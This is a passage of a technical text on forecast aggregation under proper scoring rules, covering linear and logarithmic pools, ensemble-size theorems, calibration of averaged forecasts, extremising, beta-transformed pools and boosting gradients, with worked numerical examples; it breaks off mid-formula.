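A loss is convex in the forecast q if, between any two forecasts, its graph never rises above the straight line that joins them. Let q̄ be the mean of the forecasts q₁, …, q_M, also called their linear pool. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality gives

S(q̄, y) ≤ average of S(qᵢ, y)

for y = 0 and for y = 1. Take forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9. If the event happens, their log losses are 0.693 and 0.105, with an average of 0.399, and the linear pool of 0.7 has a loss of 0.357. If it does not happen, the members' average is 1.498 and the pool's loss is 1.204. The pool does better than the average member either way, so it also does better in expectation, whatever the true probability and however much the forecasters know about the outcome. The same holds for a weighted mean if the members' losses carry the same weights.

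As with squared error, the pool can still have a higher loss than its best member. On a single yes/no event, it always does, unless all the members agree. Under a strictly proper rule, the loss falls as the forecast moves towards the outcome, and the pool lies between its members, so at least one of them is closer to the outcome.

A pool can score better than every member only over several events, when different members come closest on different occasions. Suppose Anna gives two events probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, Ben gives them 0.5 and 0.9, and both events happen. Each has a mean Brier score of 0.13, while their pool, 0.7 both times, scores 0.09. But if Anna always states the true probability of 0.9 and Ben always says 0.3, the pool of 0.6 has an expected Brier score 0.09 above Anna's. The average of their two expected scores is 0.18 above Anna's, so pooling halves the average excess but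 is still worse than using Anna's forecast alone.

### Adding more members

If the loss is convex and the members are exchangeable, adding a member to the ensemble never raises the expected loss of the averaged forecast. Jensen's inequality alone does not show this. *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) gives a short proof and credits the first version of the theorem to Marshall and Proschan, who proved it in 1965 for a purpose unrelated to ensembles. Members are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Bagged trees meet this condition, as do neural networks that differ only in their random starting weights. A fixed set of models also meets it if they are shuffled first. Boosted models do not, because each one depends on those before it.

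The proof starts from K forecasts and leaves out one at a time, which gives K smaller averages of K − 1 forecasts each. Every forecast appears in K − 1 of these smaller averages, so their mean is the full average. For 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the pairs average 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the mean of those is 0.7. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the full average is at most the mean loss of the smaller ones. With exchangeable members, all the smaller averages have the same expected loss, and therefore

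E S(q̄_K, y) ≤ E S(q̄_(K−1), y),

where q̄_K is the linear pool of K members. If the event happens in the example, the mean Brier score is 0.1167 for single forecasts, 0.0967 for pairs and 0.09 for all three.

The theorem concerns expected loss, so a particular eleventh model can still make a particular pool of ten worse. It also leaves open whether the improvement is worth having. For that, Mattei and Garreau assume a strongly convex loss, one whose second derivative is at least 2μ everywhere for some positive μ. Jensen's inequality then has an extra term, μ times the mean squared distance between the smaller averages and the full one. Leaving out a forecast q moves the average by (q̄ − q)/(K − 1). With variance σ² and correlation ρ between any two members, this leads to

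E S(q̄_K, y) ≤ E S(q̄_(K−1), y) − μ(1 − ρ)σ²/(K(K − 1)).

For the Brier score, μ = 1 and the two sides are equal, which agrees with the earlier formula for the gain from one more model. The log loss has a second derivative of at least 1, so μ = 1/2, and an extra member lowers the expected log loss by at least half as much as it lowers the expected Brier score. The actual reduction is often much larger. If a method forecasts 0.5 or 0.9 with equal chance when the true probability is 0.7, a second independent member lowers the expected log loss by 0.059, while the lower bound is 0.01.

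Adding a member to a pool can raise the expected loss even when all members are identically distributed. In Mattei and Garreau's counterexample, two members are independent and the third is a copy of the first. The three-member pool is (2q₁ + q₂)/3, which gives the copied forecast twice the weight. If each member has variance σ², this pool has variance 5σ²/9, against σ²/2 for the first two members alone. With σ² = 0.04, the copy raises the expected Brier score by 0.0022. The joint distribution depends on the order of the members, because the third forecast duplicates the first and not the second. The pool of three still has a lower expected Brier score than a single member, as Jensen's inequality requires.

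### Proper rules that are not convex

A proper scoring rule need not be convex in the forecast probability. Suppose two forecasters give 0.8 and 1.0 to an event that does not happen. Under the spherical score, their losses are −0.243 and 0, which average −0.121. Their linear pool, 0.9, has a higher loss of −0.110. If the event does happen, the pool's loss is 0.009 lower than the forecasters' average loss. The pool therefore has the higher expected loss whenever the true probability is below 0.55, which is far below either forecast.

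Reid and Williamson (2009), in *Composite Binary Losses*, give the exact condition for convexity. It involves w(q) = −H″(q), the curvature of the entropy, which also determines how heavily a rule penalizes small errors. Differentiating S(q, y) = H(q) + H′(q)(y − q) gives a slope of (q − y)w(q). The second derivative is

w(q) + (q − y)w′(q),

and it must not be negative for either outcome. Setting y = 0 and then y = 1 gives

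−1/q ≤ w′(q)/w(q) ≤ 1/(1 − q).

The left inequality applies to events that do not happen, and the right one to events that do. *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) contains a similar derivation from the second derivative of the expected loss. The table shows where four rules meet the condition, with r = √(q² + (1 − q)²).

| Rule | w(q) | Convex if the event happens | Convex if it does not |
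|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 | everywhere | everywhere |
| Log score | 1/(q(1 − q)) | everywhere | everywhere |
| Spherical score | 1/r³ | for q above 0.36 | for q below 0.64 |
| Boosting loss | 1/(2(q(1 − q))^(3/2)) | for q below 0.75 | for q above 0.25 |

The boosting loss comes from AdaBoost's exponential loss, which is e^(−v) if the event happens and e^v if it does not, where v is the model's score. Reid and Williamson show that this is a proper rule only if v is half the logit of q, ½ ln(q/(1 − q)). The loss when the event happens is then √((1 − q)/q). For the boosting loss, w′/w is 1.5/(1 − q) − 1.5/q, which exceeds 1/(1 − q) when q is above 0.75.

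Averaging forecasts can raise the spherical loss when confident forecasts turn out wrong, and the boosting loss when they turn out right, because the losses are concave there. For example, if the event happens after forecasts of 0.8 and 0.98, the boosting losses are 0.5 and 0.143, which average 0.321, while the averaged forecast of 0.89 has a loss of 0.352. If the event does not happen, the averaged forecast has a loss of 2.84, and the two original forecasts have an average loss of 4.5. The averaged forecast therefore has the higher expected loss only when the true probability exceeds 0.982, which is above both forecasts.

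Reid and Williamson also integrate their condition to show that, after rescaling so that w(1/2) = 1, a convex proper loss must have w(q) between 1/(2q) and 1/(2(1 − q)) for every q. This band is necessary for convexity but not sufficient, although they present the two as equivalent. The boosting loss, for example, stops being convex at q = 0.75 but stays within the band until q is about 0.92. *The Convexity and Design of Composite Multiclass Losses* (2012) extends the band to strongly convex losses and treats it as necessary only. The band narrows as the required strength of convexity grows, until only the constant weight of the Brier score remains.

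What happens to a growing pool when the loss is not convex? For many independent members with mean m and variance σ², the expected loss is approximately

S(m, y) + S″(m, y)σ²/(2K),

where the derivatives are with respect to the forecast. If the loss is convex at m, the second term is positive and shrinks as K grows, so the pool eventually improves with each new member. If the loss is concave at m, the second term is negative, and removing it makes the pool worse. Under the spherical score, a large pool centred on 0.9 therefore deteriorates with size on events that do not happen. Mattei and Garreau illustrate the effect with people's guesses of film ratings. Under losses that flatten out for large errors, bigger crowds did better on a film whose rating they had guessed well and worse on two films that they had misjudged by more than 10 points out of 100. Under squared error, they did better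 on all three.

### A matching pool for every rule

For every strictly proper rule with a smooth entropy, the loss is convex in the transformed forecast g(q), even when it is not convex in the probability q itself. Reid and Williamson credit this result to Buja and colleagues. If forecasters transform their probabilities with g, average the results and transform back, the pooled forecast's loss is therefore never higher than the members' average loss. The central prediction is calculated the same way, but over all possible training samples instead of the members at hand.

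In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) call the result the quasi-arithmetic pool of the scoring rule. It is the linear pool for the Brier score and the normalised geometric mean, also called the logarithmic pool, for the log score. In their example, three weather models put the chance that a hurricane hits Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The linear pool is 35% and the logarithmic pool is about 31%. The pool always exists for a yes/no event. With more outcomes, it does not exist for some rules, but it does for the Brier, log and spherical scores.

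Like the variance, the matching pool's gain over the average member is the same for every outcome, whereas the linear pool's gain varies with the outcome. The matching pool's gain equals the mean divergence from the pool to the members, which is 0.1116 under the log score for member forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9.

Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no other forecast guarantees as large a gain. Suppose some forecast q gained at least as much as the matching pool c under both outcomes. Then q's loss would be no higher than c's under either outcome, so its expected loss would be no higher if c were the true probability. Strict properness rules this out unless q = c. Neyman and Roughgarden also describe an agent who earns a score for one forecast and pays each consulted expert a share of the expert's own score. The matching pool gives this agent the largest guaranteed profit.

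A pool that guarantees against the worst outcome does not necessarily have the lowest expected loss. If the true probability is 0.7, the linear pool of 0.5 and 0.9 is exactly right, while the logarithmic pool, 0.75, has an excess log loss of 0.0064. If the true probability is 0.8, the linear pool has an excess log loss of 0.0257 and the logarithmic pool only 0.0070. The two pools have equal expected loss at a true probability of about 0.725.

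The linear and logarithmic pools differ more for rare events. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) considers an extreme weather event to which a better-informed model gives a probability of 0.1% and a less informed one 20%. The linear pool is about 10%, a hundred times the better model's forecast, while the logarithmic pool is about 1.6%. It recommends logarithmic scoring and pooling for this case, and the Brier score with linear pooling for identifying close political races, where differences near 50% matter more. But the example assumes that the 0.1% forecast is the better informed one, and which pool has the lower loss depends on the true probability. If it is 0.1%, the excess log loss is 0.100 for the linear pool and 0.012 for the logarithmic one. If it is 20%, the linear pool has the lower excess loss, 0.044 against 0.345.

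The matching pool also makes it easier to learn unequal weights. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that its loss is a convex function of the weights, so an aggregator can adjust them by gradient descent after each event. For a bounded score such as the Brier score, the total loss after T events exceeds that of the best fixed weights by at most a constant multiple of √T. Fixed weights include giving all the weight to one member, so any excess of the aggregator's average loss over the best member's shrinks toward zero as T grows, which equal weights do not guarantee.

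### Bias and variance of the two pools under the log score

Under squared error, averaging reduces the variance and leaves the bias unchanged, and Adlam and colleagues treat both properties as desirable under other losses too. *Ensembling over Classifiers* (Gupta, Smith and colleagues, 2022) examines which pools have these properties. The matching pool has both. For the log score, it averages logits, which does not change their expected value, so the centre and the bias do not change either. The variance cannot rise because the divergence from a fixed centre is convex in g(q).

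Under the log score, the linear pool's variance is also no larger than a member's. For any fixed centre, Jensen's inequality implies that the expected divergence to the pool is at most the expected divergence to a member. The variance is the minimum of this expected divergence over all centres, so it cannot be larger for the pool. Gupta and colleagues state the result for divergences that are jointly convex in both arguments, but their proof uses only convexity in the forecast.

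Linear pooling can also change the bias, because it moves the log-score centre. For a method that forecasts 0.5 or 0.9 with equal chance, the centre is 0.75. The linear pool of two independent members is 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and its centre is 0.726. With more members, the centre approaches 0.7. Whether this reduces the bias depends on the true probability, as the table shows. The excess loss is bias plus variance.

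| Forecast | Variance | Bias, truth 0.7 | Excess loss, truth 0.7 | Bias, truth 0.8 | Excess loss, truth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 0.1116 | 0.0064 | 0.1180 | 0.0070 | 0.1186 |
| Linear pool of two | 0.0574 | 0.0016 | 0.0590 | 0.0148 | 0.0722 |
| Logarithmic pool of two | 0.0558 | 0.0064 | 0.0622 | 0.0070 | 0.0628 |
| Linear pool of infinitely many | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0257 | 0.0257 |
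| Logarithmic pool of infinitely many | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 0.0070 | 0.0070 |

When the true probability is 0.8, linear pooling of two members more than doubles the bias, but the variance falls by about seven times as much as the bias rises. By Jensen's inequality, the pool's expected log loss is never higher than the average of its members'. In Gupta and colleagues' example, with forecasts of 0.8 and 0.6, the linear pool lowers the centre slightly, from 0.710 to 0.705. This raises the bias if the event is certain to happen and reduces it if the event is certain not to happen.

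We therefore cannot choose between the two pools from theory alone, since the better choice depends on which side of the centre the truth lies. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, the linear pool reduced the bias and had the lower log loss.

### When averaging logits raises the Brier score

The linear pool averages probabilities, and the logarithmic pool averages logits. The log score is convex in both, so neither pool can have a worse log score than its members have on average. Under the Brier score, the logarithmic pool can do worse than its members do on average. Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 0.01 and 0.2 to an event that happens. Their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.640, which average 0.810. Averaging their logits gives a probability of about 0.048, which has a Brier score of 0.907. The linear pool gives 0.105, which scores 0.801.

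The logarithmic pool scores 0.018 better than the average member if the event does not happen and 0.097 worse if it does. Its expected score is therefore worse than the average member's whenever the true probability is above 0.155. That threshold lies between the two forecasts, so the pool can do worse even when one forecast is too low and the other too high.

The cause is again a loss that is not convex on the scale of the averaging. As a function of the logit, the Brier loss of an event that happens has the second derivative

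2q(1 − q)²(3q − 1),

which is negative when q is below 1/3. If all the members give less than 1/3 to an event that happens, averaging their logits does worse than the average member, and the same is true if they all give more than 2/3 to an event that does not happen. Between 1/3 and 2/3, the loss is convex in the logit for both outcomes, and averaging logits is safe. Outside that range the result depends on the forecasts: Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, found that averaging logits did slightly better than averaging probabilities for a language-model forecaster on the Brier Index, a rescaled Brier score.

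### Diversity as a term in the loss

Ensemble builders often explain the success of a pool by the diversity of its members. Wood and colleagues give the word an exact meaning by extending the Krogh-Vedelsby identity from squared error to every loss with a bias-variance decomposition. For a proper rule and its matching pool c,

S(c, y) = average of S(qᵢ, y) − average of D(c, qᵢ).

The last term is the constant gain from Neyman and Roughgarden's theorem. Taking expectations over training samples and decomposing each member's loss gives

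expected loss of the pool = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity,

where diversity is the expected value of the average divergence from the pool to its members. In the table's example with a truth of 0.7, two independent members agree half the time, when the divergence is 0. Otherwise one says 0.5 and the other 0.9, and it is 0.1116. Diversity is therefore 0.0558, and the excess loss of the logarithmic pool is 0.0064 + 0.1116 − 0.0558 = 0.0622, as before.

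Diversity has a minus sign in the expected loss, but a more diverse ensemble is not necessarily better, because making the members differ usually changes their own bias and variance. When all members come from the same method, diversity equals the amount by which pooling reduces the variance, so it cannot exceed the members' average variance.

Members from different methods can also cancel each other's bias. Suppose one method always forecasts 0.5 and another always 0.9, with a truth of 0.7. Neither has any variance. Their log-score biases are 0.0823 and 0.1537, which average 0.1180, while their logarithmic pool has a bias of 0.0064. Wood and colleagues call the difference, 0.1116, the disparity. It equals the variance found when a single method produced both forecasts at random. The same gain from pooling can therefore count as a reduction in bias or in variance, depending on whether the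 analyst treats the disagreement as a difference between methods or as chance within one.

The identity changes if people average probabilities and then use the log score. The pool's gain over the average member is then

ln(A/B),

where A is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities that the members gave to what happened, and B is the geometric mean of the same probabilities. The gain is never negative, since an arithmetic mean is at least as large as a geometric one. But the members' probabilities for the event and against it are different sets of numbers, with different ratios. For 0.5 and 0.9, the ratio is 0.7/0.6708 if the event happens and 0.3/0.2236 if it does not, which gives the linear pool's gains of 0.0426 and 0.2939. The expected gain is 0.1180 if the truth is 0.7 and 0.0928 if it is 0.8, although the members disagree equally in both cases. Wood and colleagues therefore call this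 term "dependency" instead of diversity. Nobody can calculate it for a new case without the outcome or its probability.

For the zero-one loss, Wood and colleagues prove that the gain depends on the outcome, however the members are combined. The gain can be negative. If three independent classifiers are each right 60% of the time on a given case, their majority is right 64.8% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time.

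## Theory: averaging forecasters who hold different information

Bagged trees disagree about an event because each is trained on a different random resample of the data, whereas two political analysts may disagree because one has studied the polls and the other has talked to campaign staff. The analysts' forecasts then correlate with the outcome, and averaging them dilutes what each analyst knows along with any noise.

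The best way to pool the same forecasts can therefore depend on how much information the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, give an example with a fair coin and a coin that has heads on both sides. Someone picks one of the coins at random, and two forecasters state the probability that it is the two-headed coin. Each has seen one flip land heads, so each says 2/3. If they watched the same flip, the best combined forecast is still 2/3. If they watched different flips, it is 4/5, because a fair coin lands heads twice only a quarter of the time. Someone who sees only the forecasts cannot tell which case applies.

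Waghmare and Ziegel prove that, under any proper scoring rule, the conditional probability given the available information has the lowest expected loss. For someone who sees only the forecasts, the best pool is therefore the probability of the event given those forecasts. Even that can be much less informative than the forecasters' combined knowledge. Suppose two people each see a different one of two fair coin flips, and the event is that the coins match. Both forecast 0.5, although together they know the answer. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, describe merging the information itself as the theoretical optimum, but seldom feasible, because experts usually reveal their forecasts and not the evidence behind them.

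### Two forecasters with one signal each

Suppose an event has a base rate of 0.5, and two forecasters each receive a signal about it. Each signal is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each forecaster says 0.8 if their signal points to the event and 0.2 otherwise. Both forecasters are calibrated, and each has an expected Brier score of 0.160.

The signals agree in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²). When both point to the event, Bayes' theorem gives a probability of 0.64/0.68 = 16/17, or about 0.94, while the average forecast is only 0.8. When they disagree, the average and the Bayesian combination are both 0.5. The Bayesian combination has a lower expected Brier score than the average forecast, 0.118 against 0.131. The average forecast still scores better than the individual forecasters do on average, as Jensen's inequality guarantees.

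The bias-variance decomposition must include the covariance term here. If we do not treat the signals as inputs, the noise is 0.25 and the bias is zero in every row of the table.

| Forecast | Noise | Variance | Covariance term | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | 0.2500 | 0.0900 | −0.1800 | 0.1600 |
| Average of the two | 0.2500 | 0.0612 | −0.1800 | 0.1312 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.2500 | 0.1324 | −0.2647 | 0.1176 |

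Averaging lowers the forecast's variance and leaves its covariance with the outcome unchanged. The Bayesian combination has a higher variance than a single forecaster but still scores best, because its higher covariance improves the score by more than its higher variance worsens it. For any calibrated forecast q, the variance over events equals the covariance with the outcome, so the expected Brier score is f(1 − f) − Var(q), where f is the base rate. Calibrated forecasters therefore score better when their forecasts vary more. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) uses a bias-information-noise model, which treats variation that correlates with outcomes as information and the rest as noise.

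*Combining Forecasts Using Ensemble Learning* (Masnadi-Shirazi, 2017) instead treats averaging human forecasters as a form of bagging, which assumes that they differ only in their training data. But when forecasters hold different information, the average of a very large crowd is not a good target. In the example, the average of infinitely many such forecasters is 0.68 if the event happens and 0.32 if it does not, so the Brier score never falls below 0.1024. As forecasters are added, the Bayesian combination approaches certainty and its loss approaches zero.

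### Why the average of calibrated forecasts is not calibrated

The gap between 0.8 and 16/17 is an instance of a theorem that Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts*. Any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated if at least two of them have positive weight. For two forecasters with equal weights, the proof takes a few lines.

For a calibrated forecast q, E[Y | q] = q. Multiplying by q and averaging over all cases gives

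E[Yq] = E[q²].

Let q₁ and q₂ be two calibrated forecasts and m their mean. Since each satisfies this equation,

E[Ym] = (E[q₁²] + E[q₂²])/2.

The square of a mean is the mean of the squares minus a quarter of the squared difference, so

E[m²] = (E[q₁²] + E[q₂²])/2 − E[(q₁ − q₂)²]/4.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

E[Ym] − E[m²] = E[(q₁ − q₂)²]/4.

If the forecasters ever differ, the right-hand side is positive. A calibrated m would make the left-hand side zero, so m is not calibrated.

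The sign also gives the direction of the error. The pool has the right mean, E[m] = E[Y] = f, and therefore

E[(Y − m)(m − f)] = E[(q₁ − q₂)²]/4 > 0.

The pooled forecast m is underconfident, meaning that the event tends to happen more often than m when m is above the base rate and less often when m is below it.

By the Krogh-Vedelsby identity, E[(q₁ − q₂)²]/4 is also the amount by which the pool's expected Brier score is lower than the members' average. In the example, the forecasters differ by 0.6 in 32% of cases, so the gain is 0.32 × 0.36/4 = 0.0288, the difference between the members' average of 0.1600 and the pool's 0.1312. The same disagreement also makes the pool underconfident.

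*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) measures underconfidence as the gap between the loss a forecast implies and its actual loss. The pool implies a Brier score of m(1 − m), which averages 0.1888 in the example, but its actual score is 0.1312. The gap of 0.0576 is exactly twice the gain because disagreement raises the pool's entropy and lowers its actual loss by the same amount. The paper proves this for all kernel scores, including the CRPS.

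Other kinds of average have the same problem. In the example, the logarithmic pool with equal weights that sum to 1 gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, just like the linear pool. When two forecasters both say 0.8, the median and every mean also give 0.8. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows more generally that a pool that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecast does not make full use of the forecasters' information.

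### Extremising

One remedy is to extremise the average. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, use the function

t(m) = mᵃ/(mᵃ + (1 − m)ᵃ),

which multiplies the logit of m by a. With a = 2, it turns 0.8 into 0.64/0.68 = 16/17 and leaves 0.5 alone, so in the example it reproduces the Bayesian combination exactly.

Baron and colleagues give two reasons why an average needs this correction. One concerns information, and the other is noise near the ends of the probability scale. Suppose the right forecast is 0.9, but half of the forecasters have a logit 2 too high and the other half have a logit 2 too low. Their forecasts are 0.985 and 0.549, and the mean is 0.767. The errors are symmetric on the logit scale, but a forecast of 0.9 can fall much further than it can rise. Averaging the logits would recover 0.9, and with many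 forecasters the median also avoids this effect.

Missing information affects the mean, the median and the mean logit alike. Sensible forecasters who know they hold only part of the evidence move their forecasts towards 0.5. In the model of Baron and colleagues, this multiplies each logit by some c below 1, so the right exponent for the pool is a = 1/c. Each forecaster may still be perfectly calibrated, and the caution becomes excessive only when the pool contains more evidence than any single member had.

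How large should the exponent be? Satopää and colleagues derive an answer in their 2016 paper from a model of overlapping information. Many small pieces of evidence point for or against an event, which happens if their sum is positive. Each forecaster sees a share δ of the evidence, and any two forecasters have a proportion λ of their evidence in common. The model uses the probit Φ⁻¹(q), a transformation much like the logit. For N forecasters, the best pool multiplies their mean probit by

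γ√((1 − δ)/(1 − γδ)), with γ = N/(1 + (N − 1)λ).

Suppose two forecasters each see 30% of the evidence and both say 0.7.

| Shared proportion of evidence | Multiplier | Best pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Half | 1.44 | 0.77 |
| None | 2.65 | 0.92 |

The average forecast therefore needs little extremising when the forecasters work closely together, and a lot when they have separate sources. Both δ and λ are estimated from the forecasts themselves, since well-informed forecasters should give more extreme probabilities and forecasters with overlapping information should give similar ones. The estimates depend heavily on the model's assumptions, especially when there is only one event to learn from. Extremising can also make the forecast worse in particular cases. When the forecasters hold different amounts of information, the theorem shows only that the average probit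 is more likely than not to need extremising.

An exponent that does not come from a model is a free parameter, which the forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* gives as a reason for scepticism about extremising.

The right adjustment to an average forecast also depends on the base rate. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 30%. Both have evidence that raises the probability, and combining it with Bayes' theorem gives 62%. Doubling the logit of the average moves the forecast away from 50%, so it falls to 16% when it should rise. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) ask when a pool should be less extreme than the average forecast, which they call anti-extremising. This example is such a case if "extreme" means far from 50%, because 62% is closer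 to 50% than 30% is.

### Adding logits instead of averaging them

Bayes' theorem gives a pool directly if the forecasters are calibrated and their evidence is independent given the outcome. With a base rate f and M forecasters,

logit(pool) = sum of logit(qᵢ) − (M − 1) logit(f).

At a base rate of 0.5 the last term is zero, leaving a logarithmic pool with a weight of 1 on every member, so the weights sum to M instead of 1. Gneiting and Ranjan's survey of pooling formulas includes transformations, such as the probit, under which the weights can have any positive sum. The linear pool does not allow this, since weights that sum to more than 1 can produce probabilities above 1.

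Adding logits counts shared evidence more than once. The table compares the pools when the two forecasters have independent signals and when both have seen the same signal.

| Forecast | Brier score, independent signals | Log score, independent signals | Brier score, same signal | Log score, same signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | 0.160 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Average | 0.131 | 0.429 | 0.160 | 0.500 |
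| Sum of logits | 0.118 | 0.374 | 0.180 | 0.615 |

If both forecasters see the same signal, the sum of their logits is worse than either forecaster alone. On the log score, the loss from wrongly assuming independence (0.115) is about twice the gain from rightly assuming it (0.055). The average is never the best pool in this table when the signals are independent, but it does no harm when they are not. Weights between 1/2 and 1 on each logit are a compromise for partly shared evidence.

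### The beta-transformed linear pool

Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a remedy that requires no model of the evidence. It passes the linear pool m through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with parameters α and β. With α = β = 1, the pool does not change. With α = β = 3, the function is 10m³ − 15m⁴ + 6m⁵, which leaves 0.5 unchanged and turns 0.8 into 0.942, almost exactly the Bayesian combination in the two-signal example. Unequal parameters can also correct a pool whose fixed point should not be 0.5.

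Fitting α, β and the members' weights requires past forecasts with known outcomes. The method therefore assumes that the same forecasters, with the same overlap in their information, will make the future forecasts. The beta-transformed pool also uses only the weighted average of the forecasts. If the base rate is 0.5 and the evidence is independent, two forecasts of 0.6 imply a probability of 0.69, while forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 imply 0.79. Both pairs average 0.6, so with equal weights the pool gives them the same probability.

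Gneiting and Ranjan extend the method to forecasts of numerical quantities. They test such a forecast using the probability it gave to values up to the actual outcome. If the forecast is calibrated, this probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, with variance 1/12. The pool's probability is the average of its members' probabilities, so if the members are calibrated but sometimes disagree, its variance is below 1/12. The pool's distribution is then too wide, and too many outcomes fall near its middle.

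They illustrate this with a simulation in which the outcome depends on one public variable, three private ones and noise. Each of three calibrated forecasters knows the public variable and one of the private ones. The variance is between 0.081 and 0.086 for the members, 0.066 for the linear pool and 0.084 for the beta-transformed pool. The log score on 500 test cases is 1.992 for the best member, 1.922 for the linear pool and 1.886 for the beta-transformed pool. In this simulation, the linear pool achieves about two thirds of the beta-transformed pool's improvement over the best member, without correcting for its excessive width.

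A distribution can have a variance of 1/12 without being uniform. *Bayesian Nonparametric Calibration and Combination of Predictive Distributions* (2015) points out that the beta transformation controls only the variance and uses a mixture of several beta curves instead of one.

Forecasters can average quantiles instead of probabilities. For example, if two normal temperature forecasts have means of 20 and 24 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, their linear pool has a standard deviation of 2.8. Averaging their quantiles gives a normal distribution with mean 22 and standard deviation 2. *A Kernel Score Perspective* gives conditions under which quantile averaging is more confident than the linear pool without becoming overconfident. Quantile averaging still does not produce a fully calibrated forecast from calibrated members.

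### When the members are overconfident

All these corrections make the pool more confident, which is wrong if the members were too confident to begin with. Define the slope of a forecast as Cov(q, Y)/Var(q). It is 1 for a calibrated forecast and below 1 for a typical overconfident one, whose forecasts vary too much for what they reveal about outcomes. If M members have variance σ², pairwise correlation ρ and covariance κ with the outcome, their average has the slope

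κ/(ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/M).

The numerator does not depend on M, and the denominator falls as M grows, so averaging always raises a positive slope. Calibrated members have a slope of 1, so their average is underconfident. Overconfident members have a slope below 1, so averaging them moves the slope towards 1 and may raise it above 1.

Suppose the two forecasters with independent 80% signals say 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Each now has an expected Brier score of 0.1825 and a slope of 0.67. When they agree that the event will happen, their average is 0.95, close to the correct 0.941, and when they disagree it is 0.5. The average has a slope of 0.98 and an expected Brier score of 0.1177, almost the same as the Bayesian combination's 0.1176. Although each overconfident forecaster scores worse than a calibrated one, their average scores better than the average of the two calibrated forecasters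 (0.1177 against 0.1312). Adding a third overconfident forecaster of the same kind would raise the slope to 1.16, making the average underconfident again.

The 2022 review *Forecast combinations* credits Hora (2004) with showing, both in theory and on data, that linear pooling can improve the calibration of overconfident forecasters. Gneiting and Ranjan use this to explain why linear pools often succeed in practice, since the members' distributions are frequently too narrow. Baron and colleagues report that the best exponent was below 1 in some of their later data, presumably because the original judgments were much too extreme.

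Trimming can narrow or widen a pool. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014) proposes exterior trimming, which removes the lowest and highest forecasts before averaging, for pools that are too wide. If the members are overconfident and resemble one another, the linear pool remains too narrow, and removing the moderate forecasts widens it. For example, five normal temperature forecasts with a standard deviation of 2 and means of 18, 20, 21, 23 and 28 degrees have a linear pool with a standard deviation of 3.9. Removing the forecasts centred on 18 and 28 lowers it to 2.4, while removing only the one centred on 21 raises it to 4.3. Trimming cannot correct the two-signal example, because when every member forecasts 0.8, any trimmed average is also 0.8.

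## Theory: boosting on probability residuals

Unlike pooling, which combines finished forecasts, boosting builds one forecast by adding up many small corrections. Adding them directly to a probability can push it outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, if the first models have raised the forecast for a case to 0.9 and the next model's correction is +0.2, the sum is 1.1. Boosting therefore usually adds the corrections to the logit of the probability q, F = ln(q/(1 − q)), which can take any value, and converts the total back with q = 1/(1 + e^(−F)).

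### Gradient descent on a proper loss

The loss on a training case is a function of that case's logit. Minus its slope, the negative gradient, gives the direction in which the loss falls and how steeply it falls. Under the log score, the loss is ln(1 + e^F) − yF and its slope is q − y, so the negative gradient is

y − q.

The probability residual is the outcome minus the current forecast. A forecast of 0.6 leaves a residual of 0.4 if the event happens and −0.6 if it does not.

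Other proper rules give other gradients. The slope of a proper loss in the probability is (q − y)w(q), where w(q) is the curvature of the entropy, and the probability changes by q(1 − q) per unit of logit. By the chain rule, the negative gradient on the logit scale is

(y − q) w(q) q(1 − q).

For the log score, w(q) = 1/(q(1 − q)), which cancels the last factor. The table shows the gradient at three different forecasts for an event that happens.

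| Rule | Negative gradient | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | y − q | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Brier score | 2(y − q)q(1 − q) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Boosting loss | (y − q)/(2√(q(1 − q))) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 4.97 |

Under the Brier score, the gradient with respect to the logit almost vanishes for a confident mistake. If q is the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, the gradient is largest at q = 1/3 and shrinks below that, where the Brier loss is no longer convex in the logit. If early rounds wrongly push q to 0.01, later rounds have only a small gradient with which to correct it.

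The boosting loss has the opposite problem. When an event forecast at 0.01 occurs, its gradient is five times that of the log score, so a single wrongly recorded outcome can dominate a round. Bühlmann and Hothorn (2007), in *Boosting Algorithms*, prefer the log score partly because its penalty for a confident mistake grows only linearly with the logit, while the penalty under AdaBoost's exponential loss grows exponentially.

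AdaBoost's case weights are closely related to these residuals. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, show that the exponential loss of a case, which AdaBoost uses as its weight, equals

|y − q|/√(q(1 − q)),

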